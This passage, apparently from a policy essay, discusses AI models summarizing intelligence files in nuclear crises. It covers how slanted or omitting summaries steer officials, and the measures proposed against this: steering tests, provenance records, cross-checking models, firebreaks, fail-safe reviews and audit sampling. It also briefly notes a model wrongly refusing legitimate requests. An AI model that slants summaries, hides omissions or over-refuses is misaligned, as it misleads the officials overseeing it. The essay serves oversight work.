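The full file can itself mislead readers, although these calculations treat it as neutral. It repeats the informant's claim four times, and a reader with 30 minutes may count four sources. Suppose specialists with two days to study the file put the chance of an attack at 12 percent, while ordinary readers of the file average 25 percent. A model's summary that points out the shared informant and the faulty satellite brings its readers to 14 percent. Measured against the full file, the summary steers readers by 11 points, but it leaves them 2 points from the specialists' estimate, while the full file leaves them 13 points away.

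Specialists are not a neutral baseline either, because someone has to choose them and they may disagree. The human summary is a more practical baseline for deciding whether a model should replace the officer who writes summaries now, but a model could pass that comparison by reproducing the officer's slant.

Testers can avoid part of the problem by measuring how readers respond to a change in the evidence, which doesn't require deciding whose estimate is correct. They could write one version of the file with report 11, on the satellite's false heat readings, and another without it. If adding the report lowers full-file readers' estimates by ten points but doesn't change summary readers' estimates, the summary has left out something that mattered to people who saw it. The method doesn't work if full-file readers also overlook the report.

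A variant that needs fewer resources uses the staged design that Wang and colleagues applied to product summaries. Officials state a probability after reading the summary and again after reading the reports. A large change suggests that the summary left out or distorted something important, although people may be reluctant to revise a number they have already given.

### Safeguards in the output

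Officials can also restrict how a model presents information, for example by allowing only extractive summaries, which consist entirely of quotations. This would prevent rewording and invented forecasts, but the selection could still be slanted. A page of quotations from twelve writers may also be so awkward to read that hurried staff paste it into another model to make it readable.

The model can still write normal prose if the system keeps provenance, a record linking each statement to its source. The Brazilian design requires a justification that people can trace to the data sources the system consulted, so that they can accept or reject its suggestion. But such a record would not reveal an omitted report or the shared informant. A fuller record would list every document in the store, mark which ones the retriever returned and which ones the model used, and note where the bulletin got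 its claim.

Staff could ask for independent summaries from models made by different developers and look closely wherever the summaries disagree. If each of three models has a 20 percent chance of omitting the faulty satellite, and the omissions are unrelated, all three will omit it 0.8 percent of the time. If the omissions have a common cause, such as a shared retriever that never returns report 11, all three will omit it 20 percent of the time. Staff who see three agreeing summaries can't tell which case applies, so the models should also have separate search systems.

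A government could require every summary to include the strongest evidence against its main conclusion. In the crisis file, this would probably have put the conversation about umpires into summary A. But when the evidence really is one-sided, the requirement gives weak objections too much prominence, which could delay the response to a real attack. It also makes summaries longer, and Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. Officials should therefore ask whether a safeguard can replace some of the existing text rather than add to it.

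A human analyst can follow up on questions that a document doesn't answer. If an adviser asks where report 4 got its information, the analyst can telephone the people who wrote the bulletin. This works only if the analyst has read the reports and not just the model's summary. Agencies would have to keep assigning people to read raw files in peacetime, even when a model could do it faster. Otherwise, there might be nobody able to answer in a crisis.

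### Disclosure, firebreaks and fail-safe reviews

Shanahan considers explicit disclosure of generative AI a minimum for assessments that support nuclear planning. To be useful, the notice should identify the passages the model wrote, the model's version, and the prompt and documents it was given. It should also stay with those passages when another office copies them into a longer assessment. A notice that reads only "prepared with AI assistance" would not distinguish a spelling correction from summary A. If AI is as integral to Strategic Command's work as its commander says, such notices would soon appear on nearly everything, and readers would start to ignore them.

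Shanahan proposes studying how AI outside NC3 could influence a nuclear decision. The studies would rank the possible influences from the most likely to the most dangerous and include deliberate attempts to make the systems fail. Their findings would go to senior civilian and military leaders. He expects exercises to be essential but insufficient, since no simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

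The Federation of American Scientists drew policy options from its roundtable and offered them for discussion, without claiming that every participant agreed. One addresses function creep, in which a tool introduced for a support task gradually moves into more dangerous work. The federation proposes firebreaks, which would bar a tool from moving toward a higher-risk decision function without a new review, new tests and new authorization from policymakers.

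A firebreak is easy to picture for specialized software, because someone has to modify a maintenance program before it can choose targets. But an officer who has used a general-purpose language model to translate cables can ask it to rank them by urgency, and then ask what the president could do about the first one. The tool's function has changed twice, though no one has modified it or signed a form. A firebreak for such a model would have to be built into the system, for example through user accounts that permit only certain tasks or an alert to a supervisor when the requests change.

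The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants governments to extend an older practice, the nuclear fail-safe review. These reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how to keep nuclear and related systems safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The Initiative argues that AI may undermine the assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems largely behave as designed, that human judgment remains central and that people can adequately test the technology. A fail-safe review could trace a summary from an ordinary intelligence office to the president's staff, which a single office's audit would not do.

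Developers may replace a model several times between reviews. Reviewers could examine the procedure for approving new versions, and the agency could repeat the steering test at each replacement. Repeating the test would be expensive if it needed hundreds of officials each time, so the agency might use the full test for major changes and test smaller ones with a fixed set of invented files.

### What a state can enforce at home

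A government has far more power over its own staff than over a rival's. It can inspect contracts, restrict accounts, keep every request and output, and read a random sample of the outputs. If one output in 200 contains a recommendation, a sample of 600 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that does. Finding a slanted summary takes much longer, because an auditor has to read the original file and notice what is missing.

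It is harder to decide who should do the auditing. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes that five American defense and nuclear offices write a framework for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and Strategic Command would then apply it. This would bring in people who understand both the technology and nuclear operations, a combination that participants in the federation's roundtable found rare. But Strategic Command would help judge tools it wants to use. Independent reviewers, like those in a fail-safe review, would have less reason to approve a doubtful tool.

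*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that rules restrain motivated people only when someone has binding authority and violations have automatic consequences. It points out that nuclear nonproliferation restricts uranium enrichment, not knowledge of uranium chemistry, and concludes that vetoes work at decision points. If a crisis summary lacks a disclosure notice or a list of omitted reports, a duty officer should probably be able to mark it and attach the originals, but not refuse to forward it, as the paper's argument could suggest. Wrongly blocking an enrichment plant for a month does little harm, but holding back an accurate warning for ten minutes could be disastrous.

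### What suppliers can restrict

AI companies can prohibit certain uses in their contracts. The roundtable's participants thought the leading developers should voluntarily rule out giving AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons, but that commitment would not restrict recommendations. A developer could add a clause limiting its model to the information-only tasks, though a customer as powerful as the Pentagon may not accept it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that such contract terms have little force once a government can buy a similar model elsewhere.

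A supplier can also train a model to summarize a nuclear crisis but decline to compare the options. The model would have to recognize the situation, and an officer could present the file as an exercise or a novel. The supplier can't have the model refuse all exercises, because staffs need to practice. The model could also refuse when it shouldn't, for example when an officer asks it to translate the rival's own list of options. Since many military systems are not connected to outside networks, the supplier may never learn how its model behaves on them.

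Limiting the controls users see may be more reliable. A crisis system could offer only buttons for searching, translating and summarizing, with no box for typing a question. That would almost completely block questions like "Which of these is least risky?", but it would also block "Where did report 4 get its information?" As a compromise, the system could accept questions about a particular sentence or document and send all others to the human analyst.

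### Why an international limit is hard to verify

Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody could verify an international limit on AI in nuclear command. During the Cold War, states could use satellites to watch a rival build submarines and missile silos, but AI development is mostly civilian and happens indoors. Inspectors couldn't tell what a computer was doing without seeing the code it was running, and a determined government could disguise the purpose of that code fairly easily. States would also have to give up capabilities they might find useful, without knowing whether their rivals had done the same. Lin concludes that states should not rely on such agreements.

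The information-only rule is even harder to verify than the limits Lin discusses. The same model on the same computer can both summarize a file and recommend a strike, so inspectors with complete access to the code still could not tell whether a state was obeying the rule. They would need the record of what officials typed, which a government would be very unlikely to show a rival. Saltini points out that there is no simple way even to verify that a human makes the final decision.

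However, a state that cheated by secretly letting a model recommend nuclear options would gain only if the recommendations were good. Otherwise it would make its own decisions worse, whereas secretly building extra missiles may give it an advantage over its rival. Lin likewise thinks states can do much more about the risks from their own AI through self-restraint than through agreements. The need for verification therefore depends partly on what governments believe. Governments that see machine recommendations as a danger to themselves have a reason to comply even when unobserved, while those that expect an advantage in speed or accuracy do not.

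A pledge might also change what armed forces buy and how they train, even if nobody can verify it. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, offers two arguments that support this. The first is that AI affects a military more through its training, doctrine and routines than through the abilities of any particular model. Armed forces change these slowly, so an agreement made now could influence practices that will remain unsettled for years. The second is that commercial AI already has partly public standards and testing methods, which governments can refer to in an agreement more easily than secret programs. Rival states could, for instance, run the same steering test on the same invented file and compare results without revealing any real intelligence.

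*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* finds that voluntary frameworks consistently fail to restrain motivated actors. The uncertain status of the 2022 American pledge is also a reason to doubt them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

A purchasing officer can write a contract that requires every machine summary to list the reports it leaves out, whereas a 

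general promise of human control is of little use in a contract. Instructors can teach officers to look for the list, and officers who have used it in every exercise will probably ask for it if it is missing in a crisis. A rival government could not confirm that they had asked, but it could read the requirement in any contract documents and training manuals that the state published.
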